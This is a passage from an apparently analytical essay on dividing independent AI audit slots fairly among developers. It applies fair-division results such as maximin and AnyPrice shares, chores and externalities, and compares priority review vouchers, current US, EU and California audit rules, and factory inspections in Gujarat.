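These are worst cases, and real audit slots are unlikely to differ in value by factors of ten or more in such an unlucky order. Zhou and colleagues prove a guarantee of 1 − α if the evaluator knows each developer's total and no slot is worth more than a fraction α of any developer's proportional share. In the original twelve-slot example, B's favourite slot is worth 5, which is half of B's proportional share of 10. No other slot is worth a larger fraction to anyone, so α is 1/2, and the evaluator could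 assign the slots in any order and still give every developer at least half its share. They also prove a guarantee of 1/2 for two developers, and for larger groups if the most valuable slots come first.

Another approach is to estimate the shares in advance. Berlin, Eden and Feldman (2026), in *Online Maximin-Share Allocation with MMS Advice*, assume that the evaluator knows every agent's maximin share at the start but not which items will arrive. Whenever the new items can bring someone up to the target, their procedure gives her enough of them to do so. The rest go to the agent with the highest weighted value for them, and the weights favour agents who come later in the order of priority. For five developers, their formulas and the earlier results give these guarantees:

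| How the evaluator assigns the slots | Shares known in advance | No advance information |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 7/9, about 0.78 | 7/9, about 0.78 |
| In two batches | 4/7, about 0.57 | 1/5 |
| In four batches | about 0.41 | at most 1/5 |
| One at a time | about 0.37 | 0 |

No procedure that assigns slots one at a time can guarantee five developers more than about 0.44 of their maximin shares, even when those shares are known exactly. Errors in estimating the shares lower the guarantee. If estimates can range from 80% to 125% of the true share, Berlin and colleagues multiply the guarantee by 0.8², which reduces a guarantee of 0.57 to about 0.37.

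They also report that the full 7/9 is possible if the evaluator knows the complete list of values each developer will put on future slots, even without knowing the order the slots will arrive in. An evaluator with a predictable calendar and regular clients might come close to this. Otherwise, it should probably divide its slots in a few large rounds. But developers then have to forecast their launches further ahead, and nobody seems to have measured how often those forecasts would be wrong.

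Chen and Tan (2026), in *Competitive Analysis for Online Fair Division under Multiple Fairness Notions*, use a less demanding test, comparing an online procedure with the fairest division possible with full knowledge of the future. This is a good way to judge the evaluator's procedure, but a developer gets a weaker guarantee when even the fairest division would have left it with too little.

### Selling a place in the queue

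If a developer's launch slips after the evaluator has divided the slots, the developer may have slots it no longer needs and might want to sell them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already runs a scheme that lets companies trade faster access to a regulator. A company that gets approval for a drug for a rare childhood disease can earn a *priority review voucher*, which speeds up the review of another drug.

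A Korean guide, *우선심사 바우처* (이, 2026), explains that a voucher shortens the review by up to four months and that its owner can sell it freely. It doesn't improve a drug's chance of approval, and using it costs an extra fee. Prices are high:

- Jazz Pharmaceuticals sold a voucher in 2025 for $200 million, the highest price in almost a decade, according to BioSpace's *Jazz Sells Priority Review Voucher for $200M* (2026).
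- Fortress Biotech and its subsidiary Cyprium agreed in February 2026 to sell one for $205 million, as Salgaller (2026) reports in *CRADA Leads to Sale of Rare Pediatric Disease PRV*.
- Rocket Pharmaceuticals sold one for $180 million in April 2026, according to Fierce Pharma's *Rocket sells priority review voucher for $180M after Kresladi gene therapy approval*.

Congress let the programme lapse in late 2024. A law of 3 February 2026 restored it, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Grants First Voucher Under Restored Pediatric Disease Program* (2026). The programme now runs until at least 2029, which should mean more vouchers, but the going rate in April was more than $150 million, according to BioCentury's *PRVs still pricey despite renewal* (2026).

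These prices show how much companies will pay to save a few months, but not how the vouchers affect the FDA's other work. A voucher moves one application forward without adding reviewers, so other applications may wait longer unless the extra fee pays for enough staff. An evaluator that sold faster testing would face the same problem, perhaps more severely, because a specialist team is much smaller than the FDA.

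A regulator can also forbid resale, as the FDA did with its separate Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which was non-transferable and tied to one product. According to McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, the agency awarded 22 of these vouchers but none after Commissioner Marty Makary left in May 2026. Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reports that the agency has quietly shelved the pilot, though the health department says it is still running. Because the awards stopped when Makary, the program's founder, left, the pilot is weak evidence about whether banning resale works.

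A developer that sells its only audit slot may release a model that no outsider has tested. Selling one of the tradable vouchers doesn't carry this risk, because a company earns the voucher when the FDA approves its drug, so that drug has already been reviewed. Slots would also be harder to sell. A voucher buyer can choose which drug to use it on, but an audit slot has a fixed date and team, only a handful of developers could buy it, and the evaluator would have to check each buyer for conflicts and clearance.

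Resale would also undermine a guarantee fixed at the start. Suppose C gets four slots, worth its full share of 10, and sells them all to A. C presumably prefers the money, so it wouldn't consider itself harmed. But the guarantee applied to slots, and C no longer has any. A cap would also achieve little if a rich developer could buy everyone else's slots after the division.

If developers expect to resell slots, their values change before the division too. Suppose again that C can't use four of the twelve slots, but now expects to sell each of those four for money it values at 1.5. Its share rises from 5 to 8, because it can now divide the slots into bundles worth 9, 9 and 8. The evaluator could meet the 7/9 guarantee by giving C one usable slot and three to sell, worth 7 in total. If the resale market then collapses, C has one usable slot worth 2.5, half of its share without resale.

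Resale would help a developer whose slots clash by letting it sell the one it can't use. Its valuation would still be XOS, but closer to additive.

Swaps without money are safer because, if two developers agree to exchange slots, neither ends up with a bundle it values less than before, and nobody else's bundle changes. Every developer therefore keeps at least the fraction of its maximin share that it had before the swap. One-for-one swaps also stay within any cap on the total number of slots. A developer whose launch has slipped could recover some of the lost value this way if another developer wants its earlier date.

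## Do developers want to be audited?

The two-thirds proof assumes that an extra slot never makes a bundle worse. That is reasonable for seats in a popular course, but an audit can delay a launch or reveal something embarrassing. A developer might pay to avoid one, in which case the slot has negative value for that developer. Whether the guarantee still applies depends mostly on whether the developer may refuse the slot.

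### Reasons on both sides

One reason for a developer to want an audit slot is that outsiders may trust an independent audit more than tests run by a company with a stake in the results. When six companies signed a White House accord on AI in September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Developers can also benefit from outside expertise. The American testers who examined ChatGPT Agent reported two security vulnerabilities to OpenAI that an attacker might otherwise have found first.

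There is less evidence that an audit speeds up release. Drug companies pay for faster reviews because they can't sell a drug without approval, but AI developers don't need such approval in the United States. In Europe, an audit slot may save a signatory of the Code of Practice from having to justify why it couldn't find an evaluator.

Delay is also the most obvious reason not to want an audit. Some evaluators complain of short testing windows, which suggest that some developers value an earlier launch more than a longer test, although a late change to the model would have the same effect. Secrecy is another reason. Even the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could not query the main OpenAI model involved. Developers may also want to avoid bad findings. They already disagree with evaluators about what evaluators may publish, which would be unlikely if the findings were always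 flattering.

A developer can want one audit slot and want to avoid another. Suppose a test would bring it benefits worth 6, but the staff time and disclosure required reduce the slot's value by 4, to 2. If the test would also delay a launch, reducing the value by another 5, the slot is worth −3.

### The right to decline

If a developer may refuse a slot at no cost, the slot can't be worth less than zero to it. The evaluator can replace each negative value with zero, which gives

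v⁺(S) = the sum of max{v(g), 0} over all items g in S.

This valuation is additive and never negative, so the 7/9 guarantee applies. If the procedure gives a developer a slot it doesn't want, the evaluator offers the slot to someone else or leaves the team idle. Economists call the right to leave things unused *free disposal*.

The right to decline slots also raises the maximin share on which the guarantee is based. Suppose developer C, dividing twelve slots with two others, values eight slots at 2.5 each and the other four at −2 each. If C may decline those four, its maximin share is 5, as it was when a conflict of interest ruled out four slots. If every slot must go to someone, C's best split has two bundles of three wanted and two unwanted slots, worth 3.5 each, and one bundle of two wanted slots, worth 5, so its maximin share falls to 3.5.

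However, a refusal may not be free. Outsiders could take it as a sign that the developer has something to hide, or a government could hold it against the company later. If refusing costs *f*, an offer of slot *g* is worth

max{v(g), −f}.

A slot that would burden the developer by 5 is then a burden of only 2 if the burden of refusing, *f*, is 2. Under free disposal, *f* is zero, and under a compulsory audit, *f* is so large that nobody would refuse.

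### Where the present rules fall

The American testing framework of August 2026 is largely voluntary. It comes from an executive order of 2 June that asks companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The tests measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes them as an invitation to the companies.

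Outsiders can't easily tell what consequences a developer would face for refusing. In July, Hess (2026) listed whether the scheme was truly voluntary among the open questions in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. When the White House finished the framework, it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date, Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

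The accord that Zuckerberg's company signed goes further on paper. It is dated 29 September, and its signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It centres on independent audits and internal controls, but leaves the United States with self-regulation (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The pledge is still voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Since the companies hire the auditors themselves, they can presumably avoid the audits they would most dislike. Open Magazine reports that the administration is considering giving the accord legal force, which would change this.

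California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. For each new frontier model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer can comply by disclosing that it used none, so publicity is the law's only deterrent to refusing an audit.

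European law has both kinds of rule. The code's requirement for outside evaluators can make a slot more attractive. A signatory that dislikes audits usually still needs one to comply, so it values the first slot for each risk by the trouble that slot saves. Further slots for the same risk may add no value, which makes values submodular but not negative.

When the AI Office uses its own power to evaluate a model, by contrast, the developer doesn't request the slot and risks a fine for refusing it. For a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million, probably more than almost any audit would cost it.

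| Arrangement | What it asks of a developer | If the developer declines |
|---|---|---|
| US testing framework | Cybersecurity tests before release | It can still launch |
| White House accord | An external auditor by 31 December 2026 | It breaks a voluntary pledge |
| California law | Disclosure of any outside evaluation | It discloses that there was none |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluators for each systemic risk | It must qualify for an exception or comply with the Act another way |
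| EU AI Office evaluation | Access to the model | It risks a fine |

Only the last of these creates slots that a developer may be forced to take, so free disposal is a reasonable assumption for most audit slots for now.

### When every slot is a burden

Suppose a regulator will carry out a fixed number of inspections, and no developer wants any of them. Each inspection is then a *chore*, an item that an agent would rather not receive. Every inspection must still be assigned to a developer, because if inspections could be left unassigned, developers would be happiest with none at all.

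The definition of the maximin share now turns round. A developer sorts the inspections into as many bundles as there are developers, expecting to get the bundle it likes least, and tries to make that bundle as light as possible. If c(B) is the total cost of bundle *B* to the developer,

MMS = min over all partitions (B₁, …, Bₙ) of max{ c(B₁), …, c(Bₙ) }.

A fair division keeps each developer's cost at or below this share, or not far above it. *Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations* traces how the guaranteed limit has fallen, from twice the share to 4/3 of it and then 11/9. In 2023 Huang and Segal-Halevi lowered the limit to 13/11, about 1.18, which is still the best guarantee for groups of any size. Hsu (2024) reports in *Existence of MMS Allocations of Mixed Manna* that Huang and Segal-Halevi also proved a limit of 15/13, about 1.15, for three agents.

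Suppose three developers must divide seven inspections, whose burdens are 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3 for each developer. The best split is {5, 4}, {5, 4} and {3, 3, 3}, so each developer's share is 9. A regulator might instead assign the inspections in order, always giving the next one to the developer with the lightest load. The loads would be 5, 5 and 4 after three inspections, 5, 5 and 8 after four, and 8, 8 and 8 after six. The last inspection would raise one developer's load to 11, which is 11/9 of the share and exceeds the 13/11 ceiling of about 10.6. Finding the best split is the same problem as scheduling jobs on three identical machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible, and scheduling research has contributed to the better factors.

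With chores too, it is sometimes impossible to keep everyone within their maximin share. *Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations* gives a case with four agents and eleven chores in which every allocation leaves someone with at least 31/30 of her share. The previous bound was 44/43. The best factor that can be guaranteed in every case is between 1.03 and 1.18.

The proofs for wanted slots do not work for unwanted ones just by changing the signs. In the earlier proof, a developer can leave with a single slot without lowering anyone else's share. Hsu points out that this step fails for chores. Suppose three developers must divide four inspections, and all three rate the burdens as 6, 6, 6 and 1, so that each developer's share is 7. If one developer leaves with the inspection rated 1, the other two must divide the three rated 6, and their shares rise to 12.

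When there are fewer audits than developers, the standard is more useful if developers don't want to be audited. With four wanted slots and six developers, every share is zero, so any division meets the standard. With four equally burdensome inspections and six developers, each share is one inspection, so the regulator can't send all four to the same company. When there are more inspections than developers and the inspections are identical, the share is rounded up, whereas a share of wanted slots is rounded down. For fourteen inspections and four developers, each share is four.

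### Wanted slots and dreaded inspections together

A regulator's list may include slots that one developer wants and another doesn't. This disagreement doesn't by itself rule out a 7/9 guarantee, provided every slot is acceptable to at least one developer. The regulator can count a slot as zero for each developer that doesn't want it, find a 7/9 division with those values, and then move any unwanted slots to developers that find them acceptable, so that every developer holds only acceptable slots. Counting unwanted slots as zero can only raise a developer's share, as it did for C, so each developer gets at least 7/9 of its original share if that share was positive. A developer whose original share was negative gets at least zero, which is more than its share.

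Kulkarni, Mehta and Taki (2020) prove in *Indivisible Mixed Manna* that when some developers want some of the slots and nobody wants the others, no fixed positive fraction of the maximin share can be guaranteed, however small. Their example adds three chores to a case with twelve goods in which three agents can't all have their full shares. The version below has the same structure but smaller numbers.

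| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 266 | 294 | 242 | 198 | 203 | 283 | 207 | 307 | 239 | 195 | 279 | 287 |
| B | 266 | 294 | 243 | 199 | 202 | 283 | 207 | 307 | 238 | 195 | 279 | 287 |
| C | 266 | 295 | 242 | 199 | 203 | 283 | 206 | 307 | 239 | 195 | 279 | 286 |

Each developer can split these slots into three bundles worth exactly 1,000 to it:

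- A can use {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9, 10, 11, 12}.
- B can use {1, 2, 5, 9}, {3, 6, 10, 11} and {4, 7, 8, 12}.
- C can use {1, 3, 7, 12}, {2, 5, 8, 10} and {4, 6, 9, 11}.

If there are also three compulsory inspections, each worth −999.5 to every developer, a developer can make three bundles worth 0.5 each by putting one inspection in each bundle. All the items together are worth 1.5 to it, so no split can make every bundle worth more than 0.5, and its maximin share is 0.5.

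For everyone to get a positive fraction of 0.5, every bundle must be worth more than zero to its owner. There are three ways to hand out the inspections:

- If one developer takes all three, it needs slots worth more than 2,998.5, which means all twelve. The others get nothing.
- If one developer takes two and another takes one, the first needs at least eight slots, because the best seven are worth at most 1,959. The second needs at least four, because the best three are worth 888. Nothing is left for the third developer.
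- If each takes one, each needs four slots worth at least 1,000 to it. In any division into fours other than the three listed above, some bundle is worth at most 999 to everybody. In A's division, B and C both value the bundle with slot 1 at 1,002 and the other two at 999, so they need the same bundle. B's and C's divisions cause the same clash between the other two developers.

Someone therefore always ends up with zero or less, so even a guarantee of a millionth of the share would fail.

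The result is less alarming than it sounds. If the regulator uses A's division and gives B the bundle with slot 1, the three developers finish with 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5. C misses its share by one point, after receiving slots worth 999. Its benefits and costs nearly cancel, so its share is so close to zero that a one-point shortfall makes its total negative. *Mixed Fair Division* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) identifies the same near-zero shares as the reason it is hard even to compute an approximate share for mixed items.

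### When a guarantee returns

Several restrictions bring back full shares. Two developers can always get them by dividing and choosing, whatever mixture of items they face. Hsu proves that they are also possible with at most five more items than developers, provided that at least one of these holds:

- There are no more than three developers.
- At least one developer has a share of zero or more, which is true whenever its wanted items are worth at least as much in total as its unwanted ones cost.
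- Every developer regards every item as a chore.

So five developers facing ten or fewer items would be safe if at least one of them expected to gain from the list as a whole. The example above has three developers and fifteen items, which is over the limit of eight for three developers.

Standardising slots and inspections also helps. *Maximin share allocations for two types of items* (2026) proves that full shares are always possible when there is one type of good and one type of chore. A regulator that offered identical audit slots and imposed identical inspections could therefore give every developer its full share, even if developers disagreed about how many slots make up for an inspection. Liu and colleagues report another case, in which each agent ranks the items and each item matters more to the agent than all the lower-ranked ones combined. This might describe a developer that cared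 above all about avoiding one particular inspection, but the same pattern would have to hold for every item in its ranking.

Kulkarni and colleagues give two conditions of a different kind. The number of agents must be fixed, and each agent's total for all the items must not be too close to zero compared with the smaller of her totals for the goods and the chores. An efficient procedure can then find a division close to the best possible fraction, but the conditions don't guarantee that this fraction will be high. With three developers and fifteen items, a regulator could instead have a computer check all 3¹⁵ (about 14.3 million) divisions.

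A regulator could also divide the slots that at least one developer wants separately from the inspections that none wants. It could guarantee each developer at least 7/9 of its maximin share of the wanted slots, and cap its burden from the unwanted inspections at 13/11 of its maximin share of those. A developer's combined result might still be negative, but it would know the least it could gain from the wanted slots and the most it could lose from the unwanted inspections.

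Envy-freeness up to one item is still achievable in the mixed case if a developer may remove either a slot from the other's bundle or an inspection from its own, but ordinary turn-taking no longer guarantees it. In an example adapted from Liu and colleagues, two developers divide one slot worth 2 to each and three inspections worth −3 each. The developer that picks first takes the slot and later one inspection, for a total of −1. The other gets two inspections, for a total of −6, and removing one item doesn't end its envy. Handing out the inspections first and then reversing the order for the wanted slots solves this. The developer with two inspections then gets the slot and finishes with −4 against the other's −3, and it would no longer envy the other if one of its inspections were removed.

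## Spillovers and unequal risk: should each developer get an equal share?

Audits don't quite fit two assumptions behind the two-thirds guarantee, that a slot benefits only the developer that gets it and that all developers have an equal claim to slots. An audit of one company's model may reveal a flaw that its competitors' models share, a good report may win customers from them, and the main purpose of testing is to protect people who get no slots. Developers' claims may also differ because some models are far more dangerous than others.

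### When one developer's audit affects another

The easiest case to analyse is a spillover of the same size from every competitor. Let *V* be a developer's value for all the slots together, and suppose that a slot given to a competitor is worth a fraction *s* of what the developer would get from using it. A developer with the bundle *S* then has a total value of

v(S) + s · (V − v(S)).

In the twelve-slot example, each developer valued the slots at 30 in total and had a maximin share of 10. If *s* is 1/5, perhaps because testers publish some of their methods, the share rises to 10 + 20/5 = 14. A division that guarantees 7/9 of the original share leaves the developer with at least 7.8 + 22.2/5, or about 12.2, which is 87% of 14. Helpful spillovers of equal size never weaken the guarantee, because part of the new share reaches the developer wherever the slots go.

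Harmful spillovers weaken the guarantee. Suppose each slot given to a competitor harms a developer by a quarter of what that slot would be worth to it, so that *s* is −1/4. The developer's share falls from 10 to 5, and the same division may leave it with only 2.2, less than half of that share. Greater harm can make it impossible to guarantee every developer any positive fraction of its share. In the nine-slot case where three developers' partitions clash, every division leaves at least one developer with slots worth 39 or less, out of a total of 120, against a share of 40. If *s* is −0.49, the share falls to 0.8, and that developer ends up with −0.69 or less.

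Spillovers can also differ between competitors. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items With Externalities* (Ghodsi, Saleh and Seddighin, 2018) extends the maximin share to this case, assuming that no spillover is harmful. An agent sorts the items into bundles, one per agent, and an adversary then hands them all out in the way that is worst for her. Her *extended maximin share* is the most she can secure, counting what she gains from everyone's bundles. Two agents can both receive their full extended shares if one makes the bundles and the other decides who gets which.

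A small example shows why the ordinary guarantee is no longer enough. Three slots are worth 1, 1,000 and 1,000 to developer A. A gets 98% of a slot's value if it uses the slot itself, 2% if its research partner does, and nothing if the third developer does. A's best plan is to put each slot in a separate bundle. At worst, A gets the small slot and the other two developers get a large one each, so its extended share is 0.98 + 20 = 20.98. But suppose the partner has no use for one of the slots, so its own maximin share is zero. An evaluator could meet the ordinary standard by giving A the small slot and the third developer both large ones. That would leave A with 0.98, under 5% of its extended share.

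Ghodsi and colleagues prove that if each agent keeps at least a fraction α of the value of her own items, every agent can get at least α/2 of her extended share. For A, α is 0.98, so the guarantee is 49% of the extended share. In their procedure, each agent at first expects half the value of the best bundle in her own partition. The procedure repeatedly finds the smallest set of items that meets some agent's expectation and gives it to her. As others leave with items, a waiting agent's expectation falls to half the value of her second-best bundle, then her third-best, and spillovers from the earlier bundles make up the difference.

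This guarantee doesn't necessarily give a developer any slots. A's target is 49% of 20.98, or about 10.3, and A gets a value of 20 from a single large slot given to its partner. That may be fair if A really learns that much from its partner's audit, but A's own model would go untested.

Competition between developers could easily make some spillovers harmful. Connor, Narayan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Asymptotic Bounds for Fair Division With Externalities*, give the example of firms that lose when a rival acquires a patent or an exclusive licence. They prove that envy-freeness up to one item can fail when spillovers are harmful. In general, removing an agent's envy may require disregarding on the order of √*n* items, and a number of that order is always enough. That many may be needed even if every value is 0 or 1. Nobody seems to have measured how much AI developers gain or lose from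 each other's audits, so it is hard to say which of these results matters most in practice.

### Audits as a public good

The public probably receives the largest spillover. *Dividing Indivisible Items for the Benefit of All* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2025) gives each agent two numbers for every item, its value to the agent and its benefit to society if the agent receives it. In the paper's example, a laboratory director assigns two pieces of equipment. Each piece would produce a benefit of 10 if given to Bill, who is reliable, and 1 if given to Joe, who is sloppy. Giving Bill both pieces produces the greatest benefit, but Joe would still envy Bill even if one piece were removed from Bill's share.

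This conflict disappears if agents are *socially aware*, meaning that they accept having less as long as the bundle they envy would do no more good if they had it. Deligkas and colleagues show that there is then a division that is fair in this sense and produces the greatest possible benefit, and that a computer can find one efficiently. If even one agent doesn't accept this reasoning, such a division may not exist. A company competing for customers may well reject it, particularly if it suspects that the evaluator has overestimated a rival's risk.

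*Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) goes further and replaces items that each belong to someone with a list of decisions. Each decision has several options, and every option may benefit several people at once. For audits, each slot could be a decision about which model to test and for which risk. The parties with claims would then be those the tests protect, such as a health ministry and a financial regulator, rather than the developers whose models are tested.

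Suppose those two bodies have two slots to plan. A biology test is worth 1 to the ministry and 0 to the regulator, a cyber test is worth 0 to the ministry and 1 to the regulator, and a broader test is worth 2/3 to each. If they take turns, each chooses its own specialist test and gets a total value of 1. Two broad tests would give each of them 4/3. So turn-taking can leave everyone worse off than necessary, even though it satisfies several standards of fairness.

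Conitzer and colleagues define a *round robin share* as what a party is sure of if it picks last every time and gains nothing from anyone else's choices. With three parties and twelve decisions, this is the sum of its third, sixth, ninth and twelfth best values. For developer A's twelve values in the earlier example it would be 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 9, slightly below A's maximin share of 10. They then prove the following:

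- Taking turns gives everyone a full round robin share, but may miss an outcome that is better for all.
- Raising the lowest value as far as possible, then the second lowest and so on, also gives everyone a full round robin share if one first scales the values so that each party's share is 1. No other outcome is then better for some without being worse for others.
- Maximising the product of everyone's values has the same efficiency property. It also lets each party reach its proportional share by changing at most one decision, but guarantees only 1/*n* of the round robin share.

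These results assume that any option for one decision can be combined with any option for the others. But a specialist team can't test two models in the same week, and such constraints may rule out every outcome that meets the usual standards. *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (2024) addresses this problem for yes-or-no decisions.

If audits exist mainly for the public, this is a better model than dividing slots among companies, but it gives developers no claim to a slot. The ministry and the regulator could use every slot on one company's AI model and still treat each other fairly.

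### Shares for unequal claims

An evaluator could instead keep developers as the claimants but give them unequal entitlements. Let *b*ᵢ be developer *i*'s entitlement, with all entitlements adding up to 1. The ordinary maximin share does not work here. Babaioff, Ezra and Feige (2021), in *Fair-Share Allocations for Agents with Arbitrary Entitlements*, point out that with ten identical items and two agents with entitlements of 90% and 10%, the first agent's maximin share would be only five items.

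Farhadi, Ghodsi and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods to Asymmetric Agents*, propose the *weighted maximin share*. An agent divides the items among all the named agents, using her own values, and tries to keep every bundle's value in line with its owner's claim:

WMMSᵢ = max over all divisions (A₁, …, Aₙ) of min over *j* of vᵢ(Aⱼ) · bᵢ / bⱼ.

In one of their examples, an agent with a claim of 1/3 values five items at 4, 4, 4, 3 and 9. She can keep two items worth 4 each and leave 16 for the agent with a claim of 2/3, so her weighted share is 8. If two agents with claims of 1/3 each replaced the larger claimant, her share would be 7, because however she divides the items into three bundles, the worst is worth at most 7 to her.

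Farhadi and colleagues prove that no guarantee above 1/*n* of this share is possible. Here is their construction for three developers, with claims of 1%, 1% and 98%:

| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each small developer | 1 | 1 | 98 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Large developer | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 1 | 1 | 98 |

The large developer would keep slots 1 to 3 and leave slots 4 and 5 to the two small developers, but those slots are worthless to them. Each small developer needs one of the first three slots to get anything. The large developer then gets at most 34.7, about 35% of its share, and that percentage falls towards a third as the small developers' claims shrink.

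The evaluator can always give each developer at least 1/*n* of its weighted share by letting developers take turns, with the largest claimant picking first. It can guarantee half if no slot is worth more to any developer than that developer's weighted share. The example doesn't meet this condition, because slot 3 is worth 98 times a small developer's share. A very large claimant can also have a weighted share of zero. Babaioff and colleagues describe an agent with 99% of the claims to 100 identical items. If there are 100 other agents, the items must be split into 101 bundles, so at least one bundle is empty and her weighted share is zero.

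They propose the *AnyPrice share* instead. The agent's entitlement becomes a budget, an adversary sets prices that add up to 1, and the agent buys the best bundle she can afford:

APSᵢ = min over prices *p* of max{ vᵢ(S) : p(S) ≤ bᵢ }.

Suppose a developer with a claim of 2/5 values five slots at 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0. If the best slot costs 2/5 or less, the developer can buy it. If it costs more, the other four slots cost less than 3/5 in total, so the cheapest two of the three slots worth 1 cost less than 2/5 together, and the developer can buy those. Either way it gets at least 2. An adversary can prevent it from getting more than 2 by pricing each slot at a fifth of its value, so its AnyPrice share is 2.

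Babaioff and colleagues prove that every agent can get at least 3/5 of this share, whatever the agents' claims. An agent whose claim *b* is above 1/3 is guaranteed a larger fraction, 1/(2 − *b*), which is 2/3 for a claim of a half and 5/6 for a claim of 80%. The proof uses a bidding game. In each round, the highest bidder may take as many items as she likes, and pays her bid for each from her budget. The paper describes a bidding strategy that secures an agent her guaranteed fraction however the others bid.

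Overlap between slots also lowers these guarantees. The table includes results proved or collected in *On the Fair Allocation to Asymmetric Agents with Binary XOS Valuations* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026).

| Standard | Additive values | Submodular | XOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyPrice share, any claims | 3/5 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Weighted maximin share, any claims | 1/*n* | 1/*n* | 1/*n* |

The proof for equal claims doesn't carry over to unequal ones. It relies on the fact that when a developer takes one very valuable slot and leaves, the other developers' shares don't fall. According to *On best of both worlds allocations with subadditive valuations* (2026), if the developer who takes such a slot has a very small claim, the others' AnyPrice shares can fall, even to zero.

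*Fair Share Allocations for Almost All Agents* (Ezra and Garbuz, September 2026) proves that everyone can get her full AnyPrice share if the claims add up to somewhat less than 1 and each is small enough. But even if the claims add up to only 1/2, the theorem requires each to be below about 1 in 22,700, so it doesn't help an evaluator with five developers.

### What should set the weights

The mathematics works for any set of claims, so someone has to choose them on other grounds. *Fair assignment of indivisible objects under ordinal preferences* (2013) mentions an agent's contribution to obtaining the items and its justified demand as possible reasons for unequal claims. Babaioff and colleagues add the number of people an agent represents.

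For developers, contribution would presumably mean paying for the evaluators, which would favour rich companies and make the evaluators more dependent on them. The case for size is stronger, since a fault in a model with more users can affect more people. But the number of users is a poor guide to the danger of biological or cyber misuse, where one capable attacker may be enough. Need would instead favour small companies without testing teams.

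Risk is the most natural basis for weighting developers, and governments already use rough versions of it. Under the American executive order of June 2026, a classified test of cyber abilities determines which models count as "covered frontier models", and the government asks for early access to those. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. A developer would find it difficult to dispute its weight under such a scheme.

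Risk is also partly what an audit is supposed to measure, so the evaluator must set the weights before it has the evidence. And if developers want slots, giving riskier developers a larger claim rewards danger, because a company that makes its model safer loses part of its claim. That would be odd if slots were a prize, but it makes more sense if the evaluator is sending its teams where they can do the most good. The weights are then priorities and have little to do with what the companies deserve.

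### Six slots and three levels of risk

To see how much protection an equal division gives up, suppose an evaluator has six identical slots to divide among three developers. A developer's first slot removes 16 units of risk at A, 4 at B and 1 at C, and each further slot removes half as much as the one before.

If each developer gets two slots, the evaluator removes 16 + 8 at A, 4 + 2 at B and 1 + 0.5 at C, a total of 31.5. To remove the most, it should choose the six largest reductions, which are 16, 8, 4 and 2 at A and 4 and 2 at B. These total 36, and C gets no slots. Equal division therefore achieves 87.5% of the maximum.

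The result depends heavily on how quickly additional audits lose value. The table adds a compromise in which each developer gets one slot and the other three go wherever they remove the most risk.

| Each further slot removes | Two slots each | One each, then by risk | Entirely by risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third as much as the last | 28 | 29.4 | 29.4 |
| Half as much | 31.5 | 35 | 36 |
| The same amount | 42 | 69 | 96 |

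If each slot removes as much risk as the one before, all six should go to A, and equal division achieves less than half of what is possible. If each slot removes only a third as much as the one before, the best division includes a slot for C. The repeated code scans described earlier are close to the second case. One pass found 68% of what four passes found, which is consistent with each pass finding about a third as much as the one before. Audits of a dangerous model may follow a different pattern, especially if each team looks for a different risk.

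The maximin share depends only on how developers value the slots, not on these numbers. If each developer values all six slots equally and additively, its share is two slots. Two-thirds of that is more than one slot, so the guarantee requires an equal division. But suppose a developer's second slot is worth half as much to it as its first. Two slots are then worth 1.5 times as much as one, so one slot provides exactly two-thirds of the share. The evaluator can meet the guarantee and still remove 35 units. A 7/9 guarantee would require two slots each, which removes only 31.5 units, so in this case a stronger guarantee for developers leaves the public with less protection.

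Claims in proportion to risk would be 16/21, 4/21 and 1/21. If the developers again value the slots equally and additively, their AnyPrice shares are four slots, one slot and none. Their weighted maximin shares are the same except that C's is a quarter of a slot, so C needs a whole slot because slots can't be divided. An allocation of four, one and one gives every developer at least its full share by both standards, and the evaluator removes 35 units under the halving assumption.

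### Random and targeted inspections in Gujarat

Factory inspections in India provide good evidence on targeting. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of the state of Gujarat. The experiment covered 960 industrial plants and randomly assigned extra inspections to about half of them, roughly doubling those plants' inspection rate. The regulator could still direct its usual inspections as it liked.

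The plants that received extra inspections complied with pollution limits only slightly more often than the others. The random visits also found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself, and Duflo and colleagues suspected that poor targeting explained the weak effect.

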